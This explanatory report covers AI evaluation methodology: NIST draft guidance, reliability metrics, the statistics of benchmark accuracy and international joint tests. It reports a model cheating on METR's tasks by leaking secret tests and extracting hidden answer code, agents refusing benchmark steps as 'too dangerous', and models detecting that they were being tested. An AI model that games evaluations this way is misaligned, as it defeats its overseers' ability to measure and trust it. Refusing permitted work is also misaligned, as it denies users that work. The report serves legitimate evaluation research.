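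With only five attempts, though, the formula overstates the consistency of erratic agents. Five attempts often have the same outcome by chance, so the second agent would score about 0.33 on average instead of 0.16. The measure also depends more on accuracy than the researchers suggest. An agent that succeeds in 95% of all attempts can't score below 0.81, however its failures are spread. As models approach perfect accuracy on a benchmark, they will therefore look consistent on it almost automatically.

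Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over about two years of model releases while overall reliability barely improved. Agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could make them fail. Most could not predict which tasks they would fail. The researchers also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key especially distort measures of predictability. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, agents that were confident and right looked overconfident where the key was wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability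 scores rose for almost every agent.

They ask CAISI to make reliability a standard objective alongside capability, and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. In the draft, evaluators choose the number of attempts per item by weighing cost against uncertainty. They also want evaluators to vary the wording and the environment, ask agents how confident they are, report how much results vary on each task, and describe the worst failures as well as the average.

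The obvious objection is that five runs cost five times as much as one, even before any prompts are changed. Repeating each of ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs five times would have cost about $1.8 million. The burden would be lighter for the benefits agency, which would need 2,000 attempts instead of 400. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from two benchmarks, and the researchers call it preliminary. They are also asking NIST to build their own framework into its guidance.

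Reliability also matters less for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon cares whether it can succeed at all, since a determined attacker can try again. But the request for repeated runs and results by task is justified for any agent that will work unsupervised. The full set of twelve measures looks premature for a general guideline, especially the equal weights in the overall score, which the researchers say users may need to change.

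### The civil rights coalition

Eighteen organisations signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), among them the Center for Democracy and Technology and the privacy group EPIC. The Alliance tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered home buyers towards or away from areas based on race when recommending houses. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the draft's first part, where the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator can follow every later practice carefully and still miss discrimination if nobody made measuring it an objective.

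The coalition therefore wants changes mainly in the practices on objectives and benchmarks. For systems used in fields such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice, it wants evaluators to test for disparate treatment, where identical requests get different answers depending on a person's race or another protected trait. It also wants them to test for disparate impact, where a protected group gets worse outcomes even without such different treatment. The coalition argues that CAISI should count discriminatory output as a form of worst-case behaviour and fund public benchmarks for these fields. It also says evaluators should involve legal and compliance staff and keep monitoring a system once it is in use.

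The Alliance used a second model as a judge to score the answers, and it warns that the whole test breaks when a company withdraws the judge model. When its staff read the raw data, they found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

The coalition's larger requests face several obstacles. It repeatedly asks NIST to "require" tests or make them "mandatory", which a voluntary guideline cannot do. The draft mainly covers what models can do, while discrimination largely concerns what they tend to do, so much of the request may belong in a separate document. The letter also gives no figures from the housing test and doesn't name the models. Politics probably makes NIST less likely to adopt the requests, since it has dropped fairness from the expertise it seeks for its consortium.

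The coalition wants evaluators to record whether each benchmark can detect differences between protected groups. This would take little extra work, since the draft already includes a recommendation that they record what each benchmark measures. The coalition also wants them to record whether the benchmark can remedy those differences, but no test can do that. For most benchmarks, the answer on detection would be no, since the coalition says existing ones were not designed for it. But a housing authority would then at least know that a high score is not evidence about whether a model discriminates.

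### Certification, and the industry's view

The Box Commons says that insurers already use evaluation data to set prices and that certifiers may soon use the data to approve products. It asks CAISI to discuss how the practices apply when a result determines whether a product passes, and to advise on when evaluators should repeat a test after a model changes. It also wants reports that people without statistical training can use, and a separate objective for "behavioural safety", such as whether an agent hands a user in crisis over to a human.

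Certification needs a pass mark, an independent evaluator and secure custody of the records, all of which an internal test can do without. But adding these requirements would turn general advice into something close to a certification scheme, and The Box Commons has an interest in that because it writes standards for certification. Its request about repeat testing is more modest. The draft may cover this subject more than The Box Commons claims, since the Princeton comment mentions a practice on tracking results over time, though evaluators could keep old results without knowing when they have expired.

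Neither METR nor the main technology trade associations seem to have published a comment on AI 800-2. The associations' position in another CAISI consultation that spring, on the security of AI agents, gives some idea of what industry might have said. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), trade associations including BSA, TechNet and CTIA wanted voluntary, risk-based guidance that does not prescribe methods. Another association, ACT, warned that NIST would shut out small developers if it assumed that everybody has the computing capacity of the largest firms. The same argument would apply to a rule requiring every evaluator to run every task five times.

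### Comments that stay private

CAISI said at the outset that it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2. The comments above are public because the organisations that wrote them posted them. NIST has often been more open. It published the comments on its 2024 plan for global AI standards with each submitter's name, from the Business Roundtable to the campaign group Control AI. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) offered a public docket for the second draft of AI 800-1, which covers the misuse of AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the docket on agent security received more than 930 comments. In August 2026, NIST (2026) said that it "may release comments" on another evaluation draft, AI 200-2.

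Private comments make it hard to tell why a text changed. If the final version of AI 800-2 no longer recommended releasing transcripts, readers could not tell whether CAISI had found a technical problem or developers had objected that transcripts expose their trade secrets. The three public comments also give a lopsided picture, because they all ask CAISI to add something. Requests to cut or soften a practice are more likely to come from organisations whose work the guidance would affect, and those organisations have less reason to publish their comments.

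The emails may be subject to public disclosure, so a journalist or researcher could request them under freedom of information law. Such requests take time, and agencies can withhold commercial secrets. CAISI could avoid most of this problem by publishing a list of changes and its reason for each.

### How to score a model that cheats

Better test design prevents some cheating, and reviewing transcripts catches some of the rest. Evaluators then have to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheated. In June 2026, this decision changed one result by a factor of more than twenty.

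METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task that the model would complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks and knows roughly how long each takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

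| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The differences come from how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three of six) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so changes like these on the longest tasks can alter the estimate substantially.

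METR's usual rule prevents a model from gaining anything by cheating. It also makes sense for a buyer, because a repair that only fools the software checks is worthless. But it can understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The score then reflects both ability and the tendency to cheat.

Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone about as well as the honest ones. That is doubtful, because a model may well cheat more on tasks it finds difficult. For Sol, this rule also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

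Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of programming skill, but it does give an upper limit. Leaving aside ordinary sampling error, Sol's ability without cheating lies between 11.3 hours, which assumes every cheating attempt would otherwise have failed, and the figure of over 270 hours, which assumes every one would have succeeded honestly. It is probably nearer the lower figure if models cheat mostly on tasks they cannot solve, but METR's data do not settle this. The case for giving credit is stronger in a test of hacking skill, because breaking into the scoring system demonstrates that skill.

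METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement about risk largely on evidence from outside its own test, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the understanding was that these staff would check only for confidential information, and that METR didn't change any of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

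An evaluator could also forbid the exploits more clearly, repair the tasks and rerun the test. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so this might well give a better estimate of the model's ability without cheating. However, the new score would come from a different protocol, so METR could not fairly compare it with earlier models' scores unless it retested those models.

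A guideline could reasonably ask evaluators to publish the result under each rule and state which one is their standard, as METR did here. It should also ask for the definition of cheating, the detection method and the number of cheating attempts on each task. METR's definition includes any strategy that the task disallows, while CAISI's depends on whether the solution undermines the measurement, so the two organisations' cheating rates are not directly comparable.

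### Keeping and reading the logs

These scoring rules work only if somebody has kept the logs and looked through them. In April 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR, Princeton and other organisations published a method for doing this in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The analyst starts with a stated purpose and an orderly database, reads some transcripts, turns the general question into specific signals, builds automatic scanners to find them, and analyses the results statistically.

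The researchers' running example is a score that was too low. They gave agents the 40 Cybench puzzles, ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The agents did unexpectedly poorly, and when the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that declined to carry out key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Without the transcripts, an evaluator would have mistaken these refusals for a lack of skill. A quick search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed many others, since models refuse in varied language. The researchers concluded that they needed a better scanner to measure how much the refusals had lowered the scores.

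A large test produces too many transcripts for anyone to read them all, so Dubois and colleagues suggest which ones to read first. Suspicious cases include successes after very few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut, and results where an agent solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. Attempts that ended at a token limit may point to a fault in the test. Some problems are visible only in the surrounding technical records. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests, other researchers only later noticed that error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test.

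Language models can do much of the scanning. Dubois and colleagues say the models detect some explicit signs of cheating well, are less reliable in other contexts, and work best when people check their results. A reported cheating rate therefore depends on the scanner, and a finding of no cheating means little unless the evaluator explains how it searched.

The harder dispute is over who else gets to see the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that developers and benchmark owners release them by default, with controlled access where necessary, and that the field agree on standard formats and keep a public list of known problems for each benchmark. The Princeton researchers want CAISI to describe transcripts as a precondition for judging an agent's safety. They used transcripts to check agents' conduct on τ-bench and found that the most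 common violation was wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores did not show.

Publishing transcripts has drawbacks, though. They contain the test questions and often the answers, so releasing them risks contamination. Logs of a hacking test may contain working attacks. Developers also guard their models' private reasoning, and METR saw Sol's only under a confidentiality agreement. Controlled access addresses some of these problems, but someone has to decide who qualifies, and a developer that controls access to its own logs could turn away its critics.

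Keeping the logs raises fewer of these problems than publishing them. An evaluator that stores complete transcripts can rescore an old test when it discovers a new form of cheating, as CAISI did when it searched its past evaluations. The benefits agency could do the same with its 400 attempts. It could also let an outside auditor read them at the agency, without releasing any payment code.

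## NIST AI 800-3: what a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark score of 70% can mean that a model solves 70% of the questions in the test, or that it would solve about 70% of all questions of that kind. The broader claim usually has a much larger margin of error, and evaluators often don't specify which claim they are making. In February 2026, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory released NIST AI 800-3, a technical report on this problem and the companion to AI 800-2.

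According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary for general readers, evaluators commonly rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance, and miscalculate uncertainty.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all potential questions similar to those.

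*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example. Model A always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B always gets the same 52, so B's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher. But another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, because each model's number of correct answers typically varies by about 5 from one set to the next.

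A model's result on one item can change between attempts because language models produce their output partly at random. This is within-item variance. Between-item variance arises because the model's chance of success varies with the difficulty of the item. Only within-item variance adds uncertainty to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the items stay the same. Both kinds add uncertainty to an estimate of generalized accuracy, because a different sample of items might have been harder or easier.

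For n items with k attempts at each, the standard errors are:

- Benchmark accuracy: √(W/nk)
- Generalized accuracy: √(W/nk + B/n)

W is the average within-item variance and B is the between-item variance. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. These are standard statistics, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance the same way.

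Suppose the benefits agency gives model B five attempts at each of its 200 software faults. The model succeeds in 70% of attempts, W is 0.06 and B is 0.15. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from NIST.) The standard error of benchmark accuracy is √(0.06/1,000), or 0.77 percentage points, so the agency can put the model's success rate on these 200 faults between 68.5% and 71.5%. The standard error of generalized accuracy is √(0.06/1,000 + 0.15/200), or 2.85 points, so the agency can put the model's success rate on similar faults only between about 64% and 76%.

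| Test design | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 faults, 1 attempt each | ±3.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| 200 faults, 5 attempts each | ±1.5 points | ±5.6 points |
| 1,000 faults, 1 attempt each | ±1.5 points | ±2.8 points |

Repeated attempts barely narrow the margin for generalized accuracy here. Even unlimited attempts at the same 200 faults would leave a margin of 5.4 points, so an agency that can run 1,000 attempts should spread them over more faults if it has them. It still needs at least two attempts at some faults, because it cannot separate W from B with only one attempt per fault.

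### A shortcut in CAISI's own figures

In the example, treating 1,000 attempts at 200 faults as 1,000 independent items gives a margin of 2.8 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and half the correct width for generalized accuracy. Miller warns against pooling attempts in this way.

CAISI seems to have treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent items anyway. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model, gives standard errors without specifying which accuracy they describe. On OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% with a standard error of 0.8 points. That score fits 207 correct answers out of 210, or seven attempts at each problem, and 0.8 points is the standard error for 210 independent items. The results on PUMaC 2024, which has 55 problems, likewise fit four pooled attempts at each. If CAISI did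 pool the attempts, the correct standard error for generalized accuracy on PUMaC could be up to twice the reported one, depending on how far the failures were concentrated on a few problems.

The same table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME. The ± 0.0 is defensible for benchmark accuracy, but a model that cannot solve 8% of such problems would still have about an 8% chance of being able to solve all 30 in a random sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items because its intervals tend to be much too narrow. They recommend other easily applied methods, including Bayesian ones.

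### A four-point gap

Suppose model A scores 74% on the agency's test, with about the same variances as model B. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The gap in benchmark accuracy is 4 points plus or minus 2.1, so A is clearly better on these 200 faults. The gap in generalized accuracy is 4 points plus or minus 7.9, so the agency cannot tell which model would do better on other faults. NIST also found pairs of models in real data that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

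The margin of 7.9 points is unnecessarily wide because it doesn't account for both models taking the same test. If the sample contains many hard faults, both scores fall, and the gap between them changes less than either score. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each item and calculates the standard error of the mean difference. For two models with equal variances, this standard error is √(2W/nk + 2B(1 − r)/n), where r is the correlation between the models' chances of success across items.

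If r is 0.5, the agency's margin shrinks from 7.9 to 5.8 points. If r is 0.8, the margin is 4.0 points, which makes the gap borderline. If r is 0.9, the margin is 3.2 points, and the agency could conclude that A is better on faults of this kind in general. Pairing does not narrow the margin for benchmark accuracy, because the items are already fixed and the two models' random errors are independent.

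Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, pairing usually cut the variance of the gap to about half what an unpaired comparison assumes. In paired comparisons, Wang also found that the randomness between attempts is typically larger than the variation between questions, so repeated attempts help more here than with a single score. In the agency's case, with r at 0.9, going from one attempt to five reduces the margin from 5.4 to 3.2 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison with single attempts, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated attempts.

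Under Miller's formula for planning such a test, an evaluator needs about 7.85 × V/d² items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d, where V is the variance of the difference on each item. With r at 0.8 and five attempts, V is 0.084, so the agency would need about 410 faults to detect a 4-point gap, but it has 200.

NIST lets evaluators choose the kind of accuracy that suits their purpose. Wang is stricter and accepts an interval based solely on repeated runs only when those particular questions are what matters, as in a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem in mathematics. Wang therefore calls the intervals published with Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, incorrect, although in NIST's terms they are valid for benchmark accuracy. NIST's position seems better, since a developer checking whether an update has broken anything has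 good reason to care about a fixed set of tasks. But most leaderboard readers want to know about general ability, so an interval of this kind will mislead them if it is unlabelled.

### The mixed model, term by term

Keller and colleagues demonstrate another way to estimate generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Other fields use it routinely, but few AI evaluators do. A simple version for right-or-wrong items is:

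log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β + u

- p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular item in one attempt. The left-hand side converts it to log-odds, which can take any value, so the sum on the right never implies an impossible probability. The word "generalized" refers to this conversion.
- α, the intercept, is the log-odds for a reference model on an item of average difficulty.
- β is the difference between the model in question and the reference model. It is a fixed effect, because the evaluator wants to know its value for each model.
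- u shows how easy the item is. It is a random effect, which means that the analyst treats the items as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates how widely they spread.

The statistical model is "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) shows how analysts choose between them. Several AI models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, and the analysis treated the questions as fixed and the papers as random. That makes sense if the same questions will later be asked about other papers.

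Suppose α + β is 1 and the standard deviation of u is 2. The model then has a 73% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly, 27% for an item one standard deviation harder, and 95% for an item one standard deviation easier. Its average over all items is only about 65%, because the curve flattens at the top and easier items raise the probability less than harder items lower it. To get generalized accuracy, the analyst must therefore average the probabilities over the whole distribution of items. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does this by simulation.

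The UK AI Security Institute favours a similar approach. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework for evaluations whose data have several levels, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas.

CAISI ranks models across many benchmarks using a close relative of the GLMM from item response theory. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and set the log-odds of success equal to capability minus difficulty. On the scale it reports, a model with 400 more points of capability has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds on any given task. CAISI also used the method to estimate DeepSeek's full score on a hacking benchmark, 32%, from a subset of the tasks.

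### What the 22 models showed

Keller and colleagues tried the methods on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. For benchmark accuracy, it gave intervals much wider than necessary. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three. Averaging several attempts per item narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further, though its added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data.

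The GLMM also estimates the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to the models' results, and questions labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" had almost the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be unreliable even for people. An evaluator can use these estimates to find questions that need checking, such as an apparently easy one that every strong model gets wrong.

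The third finding concerns two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One has word problems about small tables, and the other has arguments to judge as logically valid or invalid. The models' results on the table problems were more consistent across attempts than on the logic problems, but varied more between questions. For a model that scores 83% on right-or-wrong questions, W and B add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so a larger W means a smaller B. To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, an evaluator would gain most from new questions on the table task, while repeated attempts would help more on the logic task.

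### When the items are not a random sample

The formula for generalized accuracy treats the items as random draws from a wider population, but benchmark builders rarely choose items that way. GPQA-Diamond, for example, keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A score on it is therefore better evidence about questions that would pass this filter than about graduate science as a whole, and an interval around the score does not correct for that selection bias.

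The DeepSeek evaluation shows how much the choice of benchmarks can change the result. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it was similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them based on their results. But it still chose them, rather than drawing a random sample of everything a model might do.

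Items can also come in related groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school maths problems with many variants per template. The standard deviation of a 100-problem score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the right score fell from 99% to 51%.

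Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The loss is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where ρ was typically about 0.03 for tasks from the same software project.

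Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu applied a similar method to 40 tasks from a single software project, none of the intervals contained the right score. To fix this, Qiu proposes estimating the correlation, ρ, from earlier results on other items or models.

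A mixed model can include a random effect for each level of grouping. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), for example, has one for each of nine subtests and another for each of 428 items. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that those that ignored grouping gave biased estimates and could suggest false differences between AI models. Hierarchical Bayesian models were the most stable on the agent benchmark, where data were sometimes scarce.

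### When the model is wrong

A mixed model can also be misspecified, meaning its assumptions don't fit the data. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, which would be wrong for a benchmark of trivial and nearly impossible items. It also assumes that the same items are hard for every AI model. DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on OTIS-AIME by 97% to 92% but trailed it on the hacking benchmark by 32% to 46%, a difference that doesn't show up in a single capability number. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a more flexible model, with a separate ability for each benchmark and items that differ in how sharply they distinguish strong AI models from weak ones.

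More flexible statistical models need more data. Wang doubts that analysts can get a reliable signal from a few questions when an AI model's answers vary a lot between attempts, and cites earlier work in which item response theory performed poorly. NIST claims only that well-specified GLMMs agree with simpler methods, and points out that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions. A quick check is to compare the GLMM's estimate with the plain average. If they differ by more than a point or two, the evaluator should find out why before publishing either.

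The intervals that evaluators normally calculate for both accuracies omit some uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that standard intervals leave out the effects of prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge model. Adding data makes this worse, because the interval narrows around a score that would have been different with another reasonable prompt. An evaluator can vary the prompts and include them as another random effect, but this requires more runs.

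### What a drafting group could require

Without prescribing a statistical method, drafters could require evaluators to report which type of accuracy each score estimates, the formula for its interval, and the numbers of items, attempts and separate sources. CAISI's July assessment would not have met this requirement. Drafters could also require evaluators who claim generalized accuracy to describe the wider population of questions and how the builders selected the items.

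Evaluators who claim that one model beats another should report the paired difference in their scores, with an interval for that difference. Outsiders can calculate this only from each model's result on each item. Evaluators could release those results with code numbers in place of the questions, which would avoid most of the contamination risk.

Requiring generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) would be premature. Few evaluators have experience with them. NIST itself calls them "one promising approach" and says that no single formula suits every evaluation. An evaluator who uses one should publish the equation, the checks on its assumptions and the plain average.

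Requiring a minimum number of items could also rule out useful tests. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, which would exclude most tests of agents on long tasks. Drafters could instead require evaluators to publish the smallest gap that their test can reliably detect. An evaluator could then still use a 30-item test but would have to disclose this limit. With the variances in the agency example, five attempts per item and r at 0.8, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more.

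## The International Network: joint tests and a shared guide

Two laboratories can calculate their error margins correctly and still get different scores for the same model because they set up the test differently. The best public evidence on how much such scores differ comes from the International Network, a group of government institutes that evaluate AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint tests and, in July 2026, a guide to automated evaluation.

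The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The work changed less than the new name suggests, since members had used their joint tests to compare methods from the start and had warned readers not to treat the results as verdicts on the models.

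### One model in three laboratories

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and met weekly to coordinate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented the exercise as a proof of concept. It acknowledged that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but that hardly matters when the purpose is to compare the institutes doing the testing.

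GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same examples, but the three scores still differed by more than 5 points. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text. A model can solve a problem and get no credit because the limit cuts it off before the final answer, or because the software can't read the answer's format. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4%. The UK scored 94.8%, and its choice of examples may explain part of the remaining gap.

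SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. This time the teams deliberately wrote different prompts.

| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

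The 9-point gap between the UK and US scores did not come from a mistake by either team. It is more than twenty times the margin either team reported, because those margins cover only chance variation within one setup. The US team had spent extra time improving its prompt. Its setup differed from the UK team's in both the reasoning and the detailed instructions, so these scores can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The Network also did not report whether the US team tuned its prompt on separate questions. If the team used the scored ones, some of the gain may be overfitting.

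Only the US team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which has questions in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team's worked examples were all in English, so the test may have understated Llama's ability in the other languages.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

The second exercise, which members presented in Paris in February 2025, avoided some of the pilot's problems. For the cybersecurity part, members agreed on the prompts in advance and used a single software framework, the UK's Inspect. The UK ran the Mistral Large model on Cybench and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each item, and other members studied the logs. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this approach saved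 time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their results.

The larger part tested safeguards rather than capabilities, but its main difficulty was grading, which affects tests of both. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts concerned privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments.

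The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the tested model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer didn't.

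The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard. Most languages had few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's team translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under Canadian law, some of the requests no longer counted as misuse, so even a correct translation could make a valid test item invalid.

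### Agents, and the settings that mattered

Nine of the ten members took part in the third exercise, on AI agents. The US is not listed as a participant, although the cybersecurity tests used CAISI's version of Cybench. The Network published the first results in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

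Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A passed about 46% of the tasks and Model B 23%, averaged over the languages. These pass rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful task, but it also failed some harmless tasks if it couldn't operate its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human reviewers marked it as a failure, while some judge models passed it.

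The UK led the cybersecurity half. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on the 40 Cybench puzzles and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Then they changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E got worse at high values; Model F hardly changed |
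| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Extra instructions to reason | Scores on Intercode fell by 1 to 6 points, with no significant effect overall |
| No Python tool, or no command-line tool | No significant effect overall, but the agents used many more tokens |

Most of these settings mattered less than the pilot would have led one to expect. The result for temperature is more interesting, because the same number meant different things for the two models. Model F also ran with two further settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely words, so a higher temperature had less room to make its output erratic. Model E had no such limits. Two laboratories could both report a temperature of 1.15 and still be running different tests. (UK AISI's *International joint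 testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, has the models the wrong way round on this point; the detailed figures show that Model E was the sensitive one.)

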